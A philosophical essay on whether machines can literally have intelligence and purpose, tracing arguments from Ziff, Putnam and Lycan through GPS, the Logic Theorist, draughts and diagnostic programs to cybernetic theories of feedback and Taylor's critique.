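In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots cannot have feelings because they are mechanisms, and only living creatures can literally have feelings. He said much the same about reasoning, intentions and purposes. He wrote that a robot may take things but will not literally borrow them, and may voice apologies but will not literally make any. Long, who defends a version of Ziff's view, stresses that Ziff's point is about language, not the difficulty or cost of building a conscious machine. As Okamoto (2018) observes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, Ziff's argument therefore does not depend on any particular technology, so better robots cannot refute it.

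Philosophers who appeal to the rules of language disagree about whether machines can calculate. Ziff allowed that robots may calculate, though he held that they will not literally reason, while Bennett and Hacker deny that computers literally calculate. If the meaning of "calculate" settled the question, we would expect philosophers so attentive to language, and so unsympathetic to the idea of thinking machines, to give the same answer.

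Hilary Putnam took up the question in *Robots* (1964), a paper about consciousness. He imagined a robot called Oscar whose internal states are related to one another, to what he senses and to what he does exactly as a human being's psychological states are. Putnam then reported an argument he had heard from Ziff in conversation. If something in your garden looks and grows like a flower, but you take it apart and find gears and tiny furnaces, you will say "what a clever mechanism" and not "what an unusual plant". According to this argument, whether a thing is alive depends on its structure, not its behaviour. Oscar is a mechanism, so he is not alive, and what is not alive cannot be conscious.

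Putnam replied by imagining a second android with the same psychology, purpose and degree of programming as Oscar, but built from soft, protoplasm-like material. On Ziff's account, we might have to call the soft android alive and conscious and Oscar a mere machine. Putnam doubted that the meaning of "alive" forces anyone to say so. He thought structure decides the case of the flower because plants do not behave much. With something that acts like an animal, and especially like a person, it is natural to give more weight to how its behaviour is organised.

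He also pointed out that people can imagine a robot in love or mad with power, but nobody can imagine a married bachelor. Ziff could answer that they do this by forgetting that it is a robot, much as children do with dolls. Still, if "conscious robot" were a plain contradiction, competent speakers should notice something wrong, and most do not.

Putnam's most useful argument here is that being an artefact does not rule out having a mind. Human beings happen not to be artefacts, but we could conceivably discover that superintelligent creators designed us and anticipated everything we say. If artefacts could not have minds, we would then have to conclude that we had never been conscious, when it would be far more reasonable to conclude that some artefacts are conscious.

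This removes one reason for denying that Oscar has a mind, but it does not show that he has one. Putnam thought that the arguments for his having one failed too, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He preferred to count such robots as conscious, because discriminating by the hardness of a body's parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. At the same symposium, Rogers Albritton objected that Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote" and doubted some of the assumptions about human beings in the description of Oscar. No actual machine fits that description, so a machine could lack intelligence for many reasons other than having a maker.

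### An organism assembled in a laboratory

The philosopher William Lycan imagined a case in which two bodies differ only in that one was manufactured. Scientists synthesise billions of human cells and assemble them into Hubert, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of an existing human being. If the original can do crosswords, so can Hubert. Anyone who denies that Hubert is intelligent would have to say that two bodies alike in every molecule differ in intelligence because people assembled one of them.

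Long does not say that, even though he thinks no robot could have a mind. He accepts that Hubert could have one, provided the cells form a growing, functioning organism, and he says explicitly that artificiality is not the trouble with robots. He therefore draws the line between living and non-living things, and Hubert counts as living, just as his original does.

Some philosophers think that a thing's history matters. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of himself. He held that the duplicate would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the people or things its words seemed to be about. A newly assembled Hubert would have the same problem. But nobody manufactured Davidson's duplicate, so the problem is the lack of a past rather than being manufactured, and Hubert could acquire a past by living for a few years.

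A defender of the definition can answer that Hubert is a person, so he is no exception to the rule that only persons are intelligent. That is correct, but the rule shows that intelligence cannot be artificial only if we also assume that nobody could make a person, and Hubert is a counterexample to that assumption.

The word "person" does not exclude machines by definition. John Locke defined a person as a "thinking intelligent being" with reason and reflection. On his definition, we would need to know whether a machine is intelligent before we could say whether it is a person, so we could not argue that it lacks intelligence because it is not a person. Jay Rosenberg, whose view Long criticises, likewise thought that a person is whatever can speak, reason, deliberate and so on, whether it is made of protoplasm or metal. Lawyers use the word more loosely still. Lavazza describes a 2017 resolution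 in which the European Parliament, addressing liability for damage rather than whether robots have minds, suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day be "electronic persons", although its criteria for a smart robot included not being alive.

### What a definition can settle

Anyone is free to use "intelligent" only of human beings, or only of organisms. On that definition, "no machine is intelligent" is true whatever engineers build, but it implies nothing about what machines will be able to do. If one of Ziff's robots takes a book from a library and returns it a week later, the book is missing from the shelf for that week, whether or not the robot literally borrowed it. Similarly, the definition does not affect the proof, partly the work of a computer, that Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch published in 1977, which showed that four colours are enough for any flat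 map.

If we defined intelligence as a feature of persons, we would need another word for whatever machines have, and most of the practical questions about intelligence would remain, including how far it extends and when to rely on it. The same goes for purpose, since we can observe whether a machine tries another route when something blocks the first, whatever we call that behaviour.

There can still be a reason to restrict a word to persons. Ziff's example of apologies shows this better than his example of borrowing, because an apology involves accepting responsibility as well as saying the words. We may reasonably doubt that a machine can accept responsibility. If "intelligent" marked a similar difference, we would have a reason not to apply it to machines, but someone would have to say what the difference is.

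English speakers once called whales fish, and could have continued to. Zoologists narrowed the word to exclude whales, and this narrower use follows a real division between animals, because whales breathe air, suckle their young and have ancestors that lived on land. An objector who wants to narrow "intelligent" in the same way to exclude machines must identify something that people and animals have, show that their intelligence depends on it and does not merely accompany it, and explain why no machine could have it. Long tries to do this by arguing that behaviour expresses a mind only when it arises from the creature's own needs and interests, and that a robot has only those of its designers. He may be right, but he needs an argument about needs and interests to show it, because his conclusion does not follow from the meanings of "artificial" and "intelligent".

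## Which kinds of behaviour count as purposive, and do machines show them?

McDougall watched what a guinea pig did and concluded that it was trying to get home, without needing to know how its nerves worked. Defenders of machine purpose want to judge machines in the same way. They choose tasks that a person can hardly do without trying, such as solving a puzzle, winning a board game, proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness, and ask whether a machine does what the person has to do.

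All four tasks have a state to reach and more than one possible step towards it. Whoever attempts one also needs a way to tell whether the attempt has succeeded, and something else to try if it has not.

| Task | State to reach | Choice of means | Sign of success | Correction after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | The pieces are in the required arrangement | Which piece to move, and where | The arrangement matches | Try a different sequence |
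| Draughts | The opponent cannot move | Which legal move to make | The rules say the game is over | Make a new plan after an unexpected reply |
| Proof | A chain of valid steps ends in the theorem | Which rule or earlier theorem to use | The last line is the theorem, and every step is valid | Abandon that line and try another rule |
| Diagnosis | The doctor has found the illness that explains the symptoms | Which question to ask or test to order | A decisive test, or sometimes nothing certain | Drop a suspected illness when a result contradicts it |

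Success is hardest to recognise in diagnosis. A puzzle solver can see that the pieces are in place, but a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because patients can also recover for other reasons. Tests of diagnostic programs therefore rely on someone else to mark the programs' answers.

### Means-ends analysis, step by step

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked on both computing and psychology, began writing the General Problem Solver (GPS) with the programmer J. C. Shaw in 1957. It describes a problem in terms of states and operators. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and Anderson (1993) explains that two things characterise it: what must be true before it applies, and what it changes. GPS chose its operators by a method called means-ends analysis:

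1. Compare the present state with the wanted state and find a difference.
2. Pick an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operator applies, use it and return to step 1.
4. If it does not apply, set a subgoal of creating the conditions it needs, and work on that in the same way.
5. If the subgoal is no easier than the goal it was meant to serve, drop it and pick another operator.

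The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run of GPS on a logic puzzle. The original uses letters, replaced here with sentences to make it easier to follow. GPS starts with "It is Tuesday, and if Ann is not at home, Bob is." It has to reach "Bob or Ann is at home, and it is Tuesday", using only a fixed set of rules for rewriting statements.

GPS first finds that the two halves are in the wrong order. It applies a rule that swaps the halves of an "and" statement, which gives "If Ann is not at home, Bob is, and it is Tuesday." It compares this with the target and finds that the first half has an "if" where the target has an "or". It picks a rule that can produce an "or", but this rule works only on statements built with "or" or "and". To use it, GPS would first have to get rid of the "if", which is the problem it is already working on, so it rejects that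 subgoal. It then tries a different rule, which turns "if Ann is not at home, Bob is" into "Ann or Bob is at home". Now only the order of the names is wrong. GPS swaps them, finds that the statement and the target are identical, and stops. The run takes sixteen goals and subgoals.

This short run contains everything in the table, including a failed attempt and a correction. The steps also depend on the target. If the target had begun with "It is Tuesday", GPS would not have found the first difference or made the first swap.

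The Tower of Hanoi shows why subgoals matter. The player has to move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. NMOER's *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* gives the usual subgoals: move the smaller discs to the second peg, move the largest to the third, then move the others on top of it. Three discs take seven moves. The first move puts the smallest disc on the third peg, where it must end up, but the third move takes it off again. A device that only made moves increasing the number of discs on the third peg would get stuck after the first move.

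This helps with the worry that a behavioural test for purpose may be far too easy to pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Searle's remark that even water flowing downhill "tries to get to the bottom of the hill" by ingeniously seeking the easiest path. But water that runs into a hollow halfway down stays there, even if climbing a few inches would let it reach the bottom, whereas GPS can take a disc off the right peg because doing so makes a later move possible. An observer can check for this difference, and so can credit GPS with a goal without also crediting rivers with goals.

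For each kind of problem, programmers had to give the General Problem Solver (GPS) the states, the operators and a guide to which operators reduce which differences between the current state and the goal. They had arguably done much of the thinking before the program started.

### Theorem proving from 1956 to 2026

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program called the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. They tested it on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Their 1958 paper, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, about half of them in less than a minute each. When one technique failed, the program tried another, and if none worked, it eventually stopped.

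Two further experiments are more informative than the score. The program could use theorems it had already proved, and with them it proved one later theorem in a single step, in about ten seconds. When the experimenters erased the earlier theorems and set the same task, the program failed. When they restored just one of those theorems as a hint, it succeeded, but in three steps and fifteen minutes. So the program reached the same result by a longer route when the experimenters closed the short one, much as the guinea pig goes round an obstacle. It also did this without trying every possibility. Newell and colleagues estimated that the best exhaustive method they could devise would need hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

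Machines now prove theorems that people have failed to prove. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computing. Unlike GPS's users, OpenAI did not have to supply a list of operators for each problem. It told the model in the prompt that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

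In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct. Alpöge had steered Claude towards the right approach, but wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

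These systems do not always recognise their own failures. The Logic Theorist finished only when it had a valid proof, but OpenAI's model produced some invalid ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) describes how the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. At that point, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. These errors are weak evidence against purpose, since mathematicians also publish mistakes and let colleagues or computers catch them. Stronger evidence would be a system that did nothing about an error after being shown it.

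### Draughts and diagnosis

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program in the 1950s that looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions that could arise and chose the move that led to the best one. It also adjusted its scoring based on experience. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play the program could beat him. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, though the best human players were still much better. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program Chinook could no longer lose. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today the best human players would lose nearly every game against an ordinary engine.

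MYCIN, a diagnostic program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules drawn from interviews with specialists in infectious disease. It could do nothing outside its own small field. It started from a possible conclusion, worked back to the facts that would support it, and asked the doctor for any that were missing. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty.

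In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents. Starting from a patient's first complaint, it has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, taking the tests' cost into account. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests it chose also cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

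The comparison somewhat favours the machine. The cases were simulations, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that very hard cases usually go to specialists or teams, whereas these physicians were generalists working alone. It also reports that the language model GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 each. Coordinating several agents added only about four percentage points but saved about $3,000 per case. So most of the accuracy came from the language model, and coordination improved the choice of means more than the accuracy, because it reached the same kind of answer with cheaper tests.

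### Competence and aiming

All these results show competence, meaning that the machine can reliably bring about a certain outcome, but they do not yet show that it aims at that outcome. To aim at an outcome, a system has to do what it does *because* doing so tends to bring that outcome about.

Samuel's program shows that a machine can be competent enough to find winning moves and still not use them to win. When it was well ahead, it often found several moves that would all lead to a win. It scored them equally, so it had no basis for choosing a quick win over a slow one, and it could keep moving around the board without finishing the game. Samuel got it to use these moves to win by changing the scoring to favour quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones, which he described as giving the program a sense of direction.

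In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a vast stored list of possible conversations. A chess player of the same kind would use a table that gives a winning move, or failing that a drawing one, for every position. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build the whole table, but chess engines can consult tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces. The draughts program Chinook has a similar database of about 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

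The full table would have a reply to every move an opponent made. If the opponent blocked one line of attack, it would produce another. Judged by its play, it would look at least as purposeful as any engine. Yet each entry is independent of the others, and nothing in the table compares a move with its likely result.

Changing the target shows the difference between the engine and the table. In one variant of chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A programmer can make a simple engine pursue this target by changing the legal moves and how it scores positions, and the same search will then find quite different moves. With the table, the programmer would have to replace the entries one by one. The engine uses the target to choose its moves, whereas the table contains only choices that somebody worked out earlier with a target in mind. Chinook's makers calculated its database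 by working backwards from finished games, so the calculation selected moves for their results and the finished database only stores what it found.

A still larger table could cover the new game too, and for any finite set of tests there could be a table that passes them all. Behaviour therefore never strictly proves that a system is aiming at something. But we rarely need such proof, because we can usually look inside the machine or set a problem whose answer nobody could have stored.

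Behaviour that relies on stored answers can still be purposive. When a chess game comes down to seven pieces, an engine may stop searching and look up its moves in a table, but it would be strange to say that it has stopped trying to win. People who have memorised an ending also recall the moves instead of working them out. Whether the behaviour is purposive depends on whether the system would do something else if the stored answer no longer led to the result.

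An agent that changes its plan when blocked gives us more evidence about its goals than a chess engine does, because it can fail in more ways. Suppose someone asks a software agent to get her to a meeting in Leeds by noon on Tuesday. The train is full, so the agent looks for a coach. This suggests that it is aiming at more than buying a train ticket, but a fixed instruction to try coaches after trains would produce the same behaviour. We would learn more by offering it a cheaper coach that arrives at two, moving the meeting to York, or mentioning that a friend has offered her a lift. An agent that aims at getting her there on time will reject the late coach, change the destination and stop looking for tickets once the lift is certain. If it keeps buying tickets after she has accepted the lift, "buying tickets" describes its goal better than "getting her to the meeting".

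The last test is particularly useful because the result comes about without the agent's help. McDougall's guinea pig passes a similar test if it stops running when someone puts it back in its hole. Philosophers have tried to turn such tests into exact conditions, such as reaching the same outcome by different routes and compensating for disturbances. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on AI systems.

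The recent results in mathematics make the lookup table an unlikely explanation, because an open problem has no known proof to look up. The blog post *Slopocalypse*, which is very critical of OpenAI's release, asks whether the model might have had access to mathematicians' private work. That could explain a particular result, but hardly hundreds of them in different branches of mathematics, and nobody is known to have had an unpublished proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Diagnosis gives weaker evidence, because the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are published and a model might remember the answers from training. The order in which a system asks its questions, and whether it drops a suspected illness when a test contradicts it, are better evidence of what it is aiming at than the percentage it gets right.

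Even when a machine is clearly aiming at something, its goal may not be what people value in the task. *Slopocalypse* complains that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, although this is only a proxy for new understanding, which is what really matters. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that mathematicians still had no conventional, readable explanation of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after the checkers had accepted it, and Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The work had produced a proof that a computer could verify, but this does not show that Claude was also trying to help people understand prime numbers.

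### Does the test assume what it should prove?

An objector can accept every result so far and still reject the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that machines can act intelligently "weak AI", and the view that such actions can be real intelligence "strong AI". We can similarly distinguish between acting as if one had a purpose and really having one. The objector says that we take a person who tries another route to be pursuing a goal because we already know that people have goals. We do not know this about machines, so we would be assuming the answer if we counted the same behaviour as evidence in both cases.

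The objector is right that the inference from people to machines needs some support. But we think guinea pigs have goals largely because of what they do when someone blocks their way. If the same kind of behaviour is evidence of goals in a guinea pig but not in a machine, the objector has to identify a relevant difference between them that evidence could reveal. Otherwise the same doubt would apply to guinea pigs and to other people, whose purposes we also judge largely by what they say and do.

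Some objectors say that a machine merely follows its program, but following a program does not rule out pursuing a goal. GPS's program consisted largely of instructions for finding differences from a target and removing them. Another reply is that a program's behaviour can be hard to predict. Newell and colleagues had written every instruction in the Logic Theorist, but they observed that the only way to predict its behaviour in detail was to have someone work through the program by hand. This reply is weaker, because the weather is also hard to predict and has no goals.

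Objectors may also say that machines get the same results by a different process. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", but replied that a fully specified process that does the job is strong evidence when no rival theory can offer one. They also proposed that psychologists compare the Logic Theorist's printed record of the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried with what people say when they solve similar problems aloud. In chess the processes clearly differ, because engines examine vastly more positions than people do. But different processes can serve the same purpose, as when a bat hunts moths by echo and a nightjar hunts them by sight.

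A third suggestion is that real purposes are not confined to one narrow task. Samuel's program and MYCIN were each confined in this way. Evidence can reveal such a difference between machines and purposive beings, but the difference can also disappear as machines change. OpenAI's model worked on problems from number theory to mathematical physics, and GPT-5, which got most of the hard medical cases right with only a short prompt, is a general-purpose language model.

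Being alive is also an observable difference between animals and machines. An objector who relies on it has met the demand to name a difference, but still has to explain why looking for another way round an obstacle should count as trying only when a living thing does it.

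## Does steering by feedback amount to having a purpose?

Blocking a machine's route can show that it corrects its course, but not how, or whether correcting a course is enough for having a purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered an answer meant to cover torpedoes, cats and people. It called behaviour purposeful if it is directed to a goal, and teleological if the remaining distance from the goal controls it.

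Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for anti-aircraft guns, meant to predict where a plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

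### Behaviour seen from outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats any object it studies as a closed box. The object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. The paper leaves the object's materials and internal organisation to what it calls "functional" study.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledged that functional study reveals deep differences between organisms and machines. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, whereas a 1940s television receiver scanned an image point by point, like a retina with one very fast cone. But an observer can see both an animal and a machine follow a moving light, and the three thought the same broad classes of behaviour applied to both.

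"Behaviour" here means any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. Since that covers almost everything, the paper narrows it in stages. Each row of the table after the first subdivides the first class named in the row above, except the last, which divides predictive behaviour by degree.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy for its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
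| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Lifting a glass to drink is purposeful, and a roulette wheel's spin is random |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way | A target-seeking torpedo uses such signals, but a snake strikes at a frog too fast to use any |
| Predictive or not | Whether the object steers for where its target is going to be | A cat runs to intercept a mouse, but an amoeba only follows a source |
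| Order of prediction | How many paths the object has to foresee | The cat foresees one path, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target foresees two |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hoped that the orders of prediction would suggest increasingly complex tests of animal behaviour. They thought a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because it can learn only distance from the strength of a scent. They guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order, while people may be capable of much higher ones. If so, one of the gaps between people and other mammals would be a matter of degree.

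The row on purpose matters most for machines. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and defines a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event, in time or space, as when a torpedo hits a ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that purpose in voluntary action is not merely a matter of interpretation. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, and the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order.

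This describes drinking well, but it does not fit the paper's method. We know what we have chosen without watching our own output, so the description relies on inside knowledge that the method excludes.

### Why a torpedo passes and a clock fails

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to behave without purpose. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any particular final condition. A gun's owner may use it to hit something but could just as well fire it at random, because hitting something is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful". Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

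The argument about the gun needs some repair, because a crew could also launch a torpedo at random. The two weapons differ in what happens after they are fired. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on "internal purpose" in cybernetics, observes that the target has no influence on how a gun works, whereas the appearance of a target changes the whole operation of a target-seeking machine. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, while a bullet stays on its course. By this test, a clock that corrects itself by a radio time signal has a better claim to a purpose than an ordinary clock.

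"Intrinsically" here means that reaching the goal is part of how the machine works, not that the machine would have the goal whatever anyone else wanted. Engineers built the torpedo's goal into it for a navy, so the paper leaves open whether the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic in the usual sense.

### Negative feedback in numbers

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains negative feedback with a lavatory cistern. When someone flushes, the water level drops and a float sinks, which opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float until it closes the valve. A drop in the water level thus causes the level to rise again. In positive feedback, a change causes further change in the same direction. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it to be amplified again, until the room fills with a howl.

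Suppose a machine is 10 metres to the right of its line and corrects a fraction *k* of the remaining error at each step. Each step then multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), so after *n* steps the error is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ metres. A negative error means the machine is to the left of the line.

| *k* | Error after one, two and three steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | The machine closes in from one side |
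| 1.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 | It overshoots each time, but by less |
| 2 | −10, 10, −10 | It swings from side to side for ever |
| 2.2 | −12, 14.4, −17.28 | It overshoots each time, and by more |

With *k* = 2.2, every correction is in the right direction, but each is so large that it creates a bigger error on the other side. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a similar machine that steers towards a light. When the light moves, the machine overshoots badly, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and finally misses.

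Late information can have the same effect as excessive correction. With *k* = 1.2 and no delay, the errors are 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08, and the machine soon settles. If each correction responds to the error one step earlier, and the machine is still 10 metres out when the first correction arrives, the next errors are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.12, because the machine keeps correcting an error it has already removed. Delay also forces the snake to strike without feedback, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

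In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that when he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth about oscillations in the nervous system, Rosenblueth told them about purpose tremor. A patient with damage to the cerebellum may show no obvious trouble at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. The 1943 paper suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

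The resemblance is good evidence that people steer their hands by feedback, but the patient is an awkward example for anyone who wants to *identify* purpose with feedback. In the paper's terms, his feedback has changed from negative to positive, so his behaviour should no longer count as teleological. Yet he intends to drink the water throughout, even though his steering fails. One could reply on the paper's behalf that he and the machine with *k* = 2.2 both still aim at something, because each correction opposes the error even when it is too large. But then aiming depends on which error a system responds to, not on whether the error shrinks.

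The snake example is also a problem, because Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback but wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog starts the strike, whereas in teleological behaviour signals keep modifying the movement until it ends. This reading removes the contradiction, but a signal that merely starts a movement, as pressing a button starts a doorbell ringing, is not feedback in the sense of the calculation above.

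### Is a purposeful machine still deterministic?

In the calculation, the starting error and *k* fix every later error, so the machine is completely deterministic, yet it still closes in on its line. Rosenblueth and colleagues made the general point that teleology is opposed to non-teleology, not to determinism. They blamed teleology's bad name on the old worry about backward causation, and thought scientists had discarded the useful idea of purpose along with backward causation.

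So far this is convincing. The paper goes further, however, and claims that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas, who finds this very odd, considers three readings:

- The authors may have been contrasting one-way causes with the circular kind found in a feedback loop.
- They may have meant that "purpose" is a useful description and does not explain anything.
- They may have thought that causes belong to the functional study of a thing's insides and purposes to the study of its behaviour, so that asking how a purpose could cause anything mixes up the two.

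Nahas thinks the third reading most likely, because the paper ends by saying that teleology concerns behaviour and not "functional relationships".

We do not need any of the readings to avoid treating future events as causes. Present facts explain each movement of the cistern's float or a thermostat's switch, and even in a feedback loop every cause comes before its effect. The third reading also has a drawback, because if purposes belong only to a way of studying behaviour, then "the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship" describes a pattern without explaining why the torpedo turned. To explain that, we have to look at the microphones and rudder.

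### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, went through the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* one at a time. He noticed that, under its definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things are moving around it. He was right, but the objection does little to weaken the paper's argument. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* had already said that "behaviour" was too broad a term to be useful until it was divided up, and an object that does nothing is not active.

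Taylor's remark that they never defined "correlation" is more damaging. He took them to intend the word in its ordinary sense, in which things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But a bullet ends up in a definite spatial relation to whatever wall it hits, and so does a dropped plate to the floor. "Correlation" therefore doesn't give the definition a way to tell a goal from any other result.

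He also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. As Rózsahegyi reports, they held that human purposes were irrelevant. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit. During the war, Allied ships had towed noisy decoys, and German acoustic torpedoes steered for them. The crews who fired the torpedoes wanted to sink ships, but anyone who plotted the torpedoes' courses could work out that they were homing on noise. So Rosenblueth and Wiener were right that we can discover what a machine steers towards without asking what its makers intended.

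Their examples raise another problem, which Rózsahegyi takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition but also speaks of signals coming *from* the goal. A collision that has not happened cannot send signals, so the goal would have to be the ship. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also allowed that a light-sensitive machine might have the goal of avoiding light. The same lamp could guide one machine towards it and another away. The two machines would have opposite goals, so the goal cannot simply be the lamp. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal is a relation between the machine and the lamp, and that the machine's structure determines which relation. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this if they spoke of signals about the present error instead of signals from the goal. They would have to say something similar about a thermostat, which has no target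 object.

The best-known example in the reply is a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. It makes no difference to some questions, such as whether the car will follow the man round a corner. The answer depends on how the car responds to his movements, and a driver and a control system could respond identically.

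Suppose a driver steers at a person he thinks is a cardboard dummy. Until the collision he steers exactly as a murderer would, yet he is not trying to run anyone down. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that he would brake if we told him the truth, so the difference would show in his behaviour. That reply is fair and fits their method, since what we tell him is an input, but it works by finding out what he believes. Two drivers can steer by feedback in the same way and have different purposes, so the steering alone does not determine what the purpose is.

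Taylor's own account explains this case. Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that he attacked their conception of purpose without offering one of his own. In a rejoinder he conceded this but denied that it weakened his criticisms, and he was right, because one can find a flaw in a definition without having a better one. He then proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires something and acts in a way that he or she believes will bring it about. The belief may be tacit. Taylor said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair at all.

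This account also better explains how people can pursue things that do not exist. Someone may spend an afternoon looking for a ring that a thief melted down last year. No signal from the ring guides her, and there is no distance between her and it to reduce, but she is certainly looking for it. A defender of feedback would have to find some other error she is correcting, such as the number of drawers she has not yet searched, but those drawers are relevant because she believes the ring might be in them.

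Taylor's argument only partly succeeds, though. Human purpose involves more than feedback, but his definition does not rule out machines having beliefs and desires. Since he counts beliefs that a person has never thought about, he also needs to explain why a torpedo that turns towards a noise does not tacitly believe that something is there.

Taylor also observed that the theory was not new. More than thirty years earlier, the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed what Taylor considered a virtually identical thesis, with thermostats and steam-engine governors among the examples. Wiener had studied at Harvard and, according to Nahas, corresponded with Perry. But Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* started from the idea that a purposive action is determined by its agreement with the agent's *expectation*, which is closer to Taylor's definition than to the way a cistern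 works.

### Compass needles and cooling tea

The original classification allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful. Nahas notes that in their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, and gave a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. Seven years earlier, they had used a roulette wheel without the added weight as their model of purposelessness.

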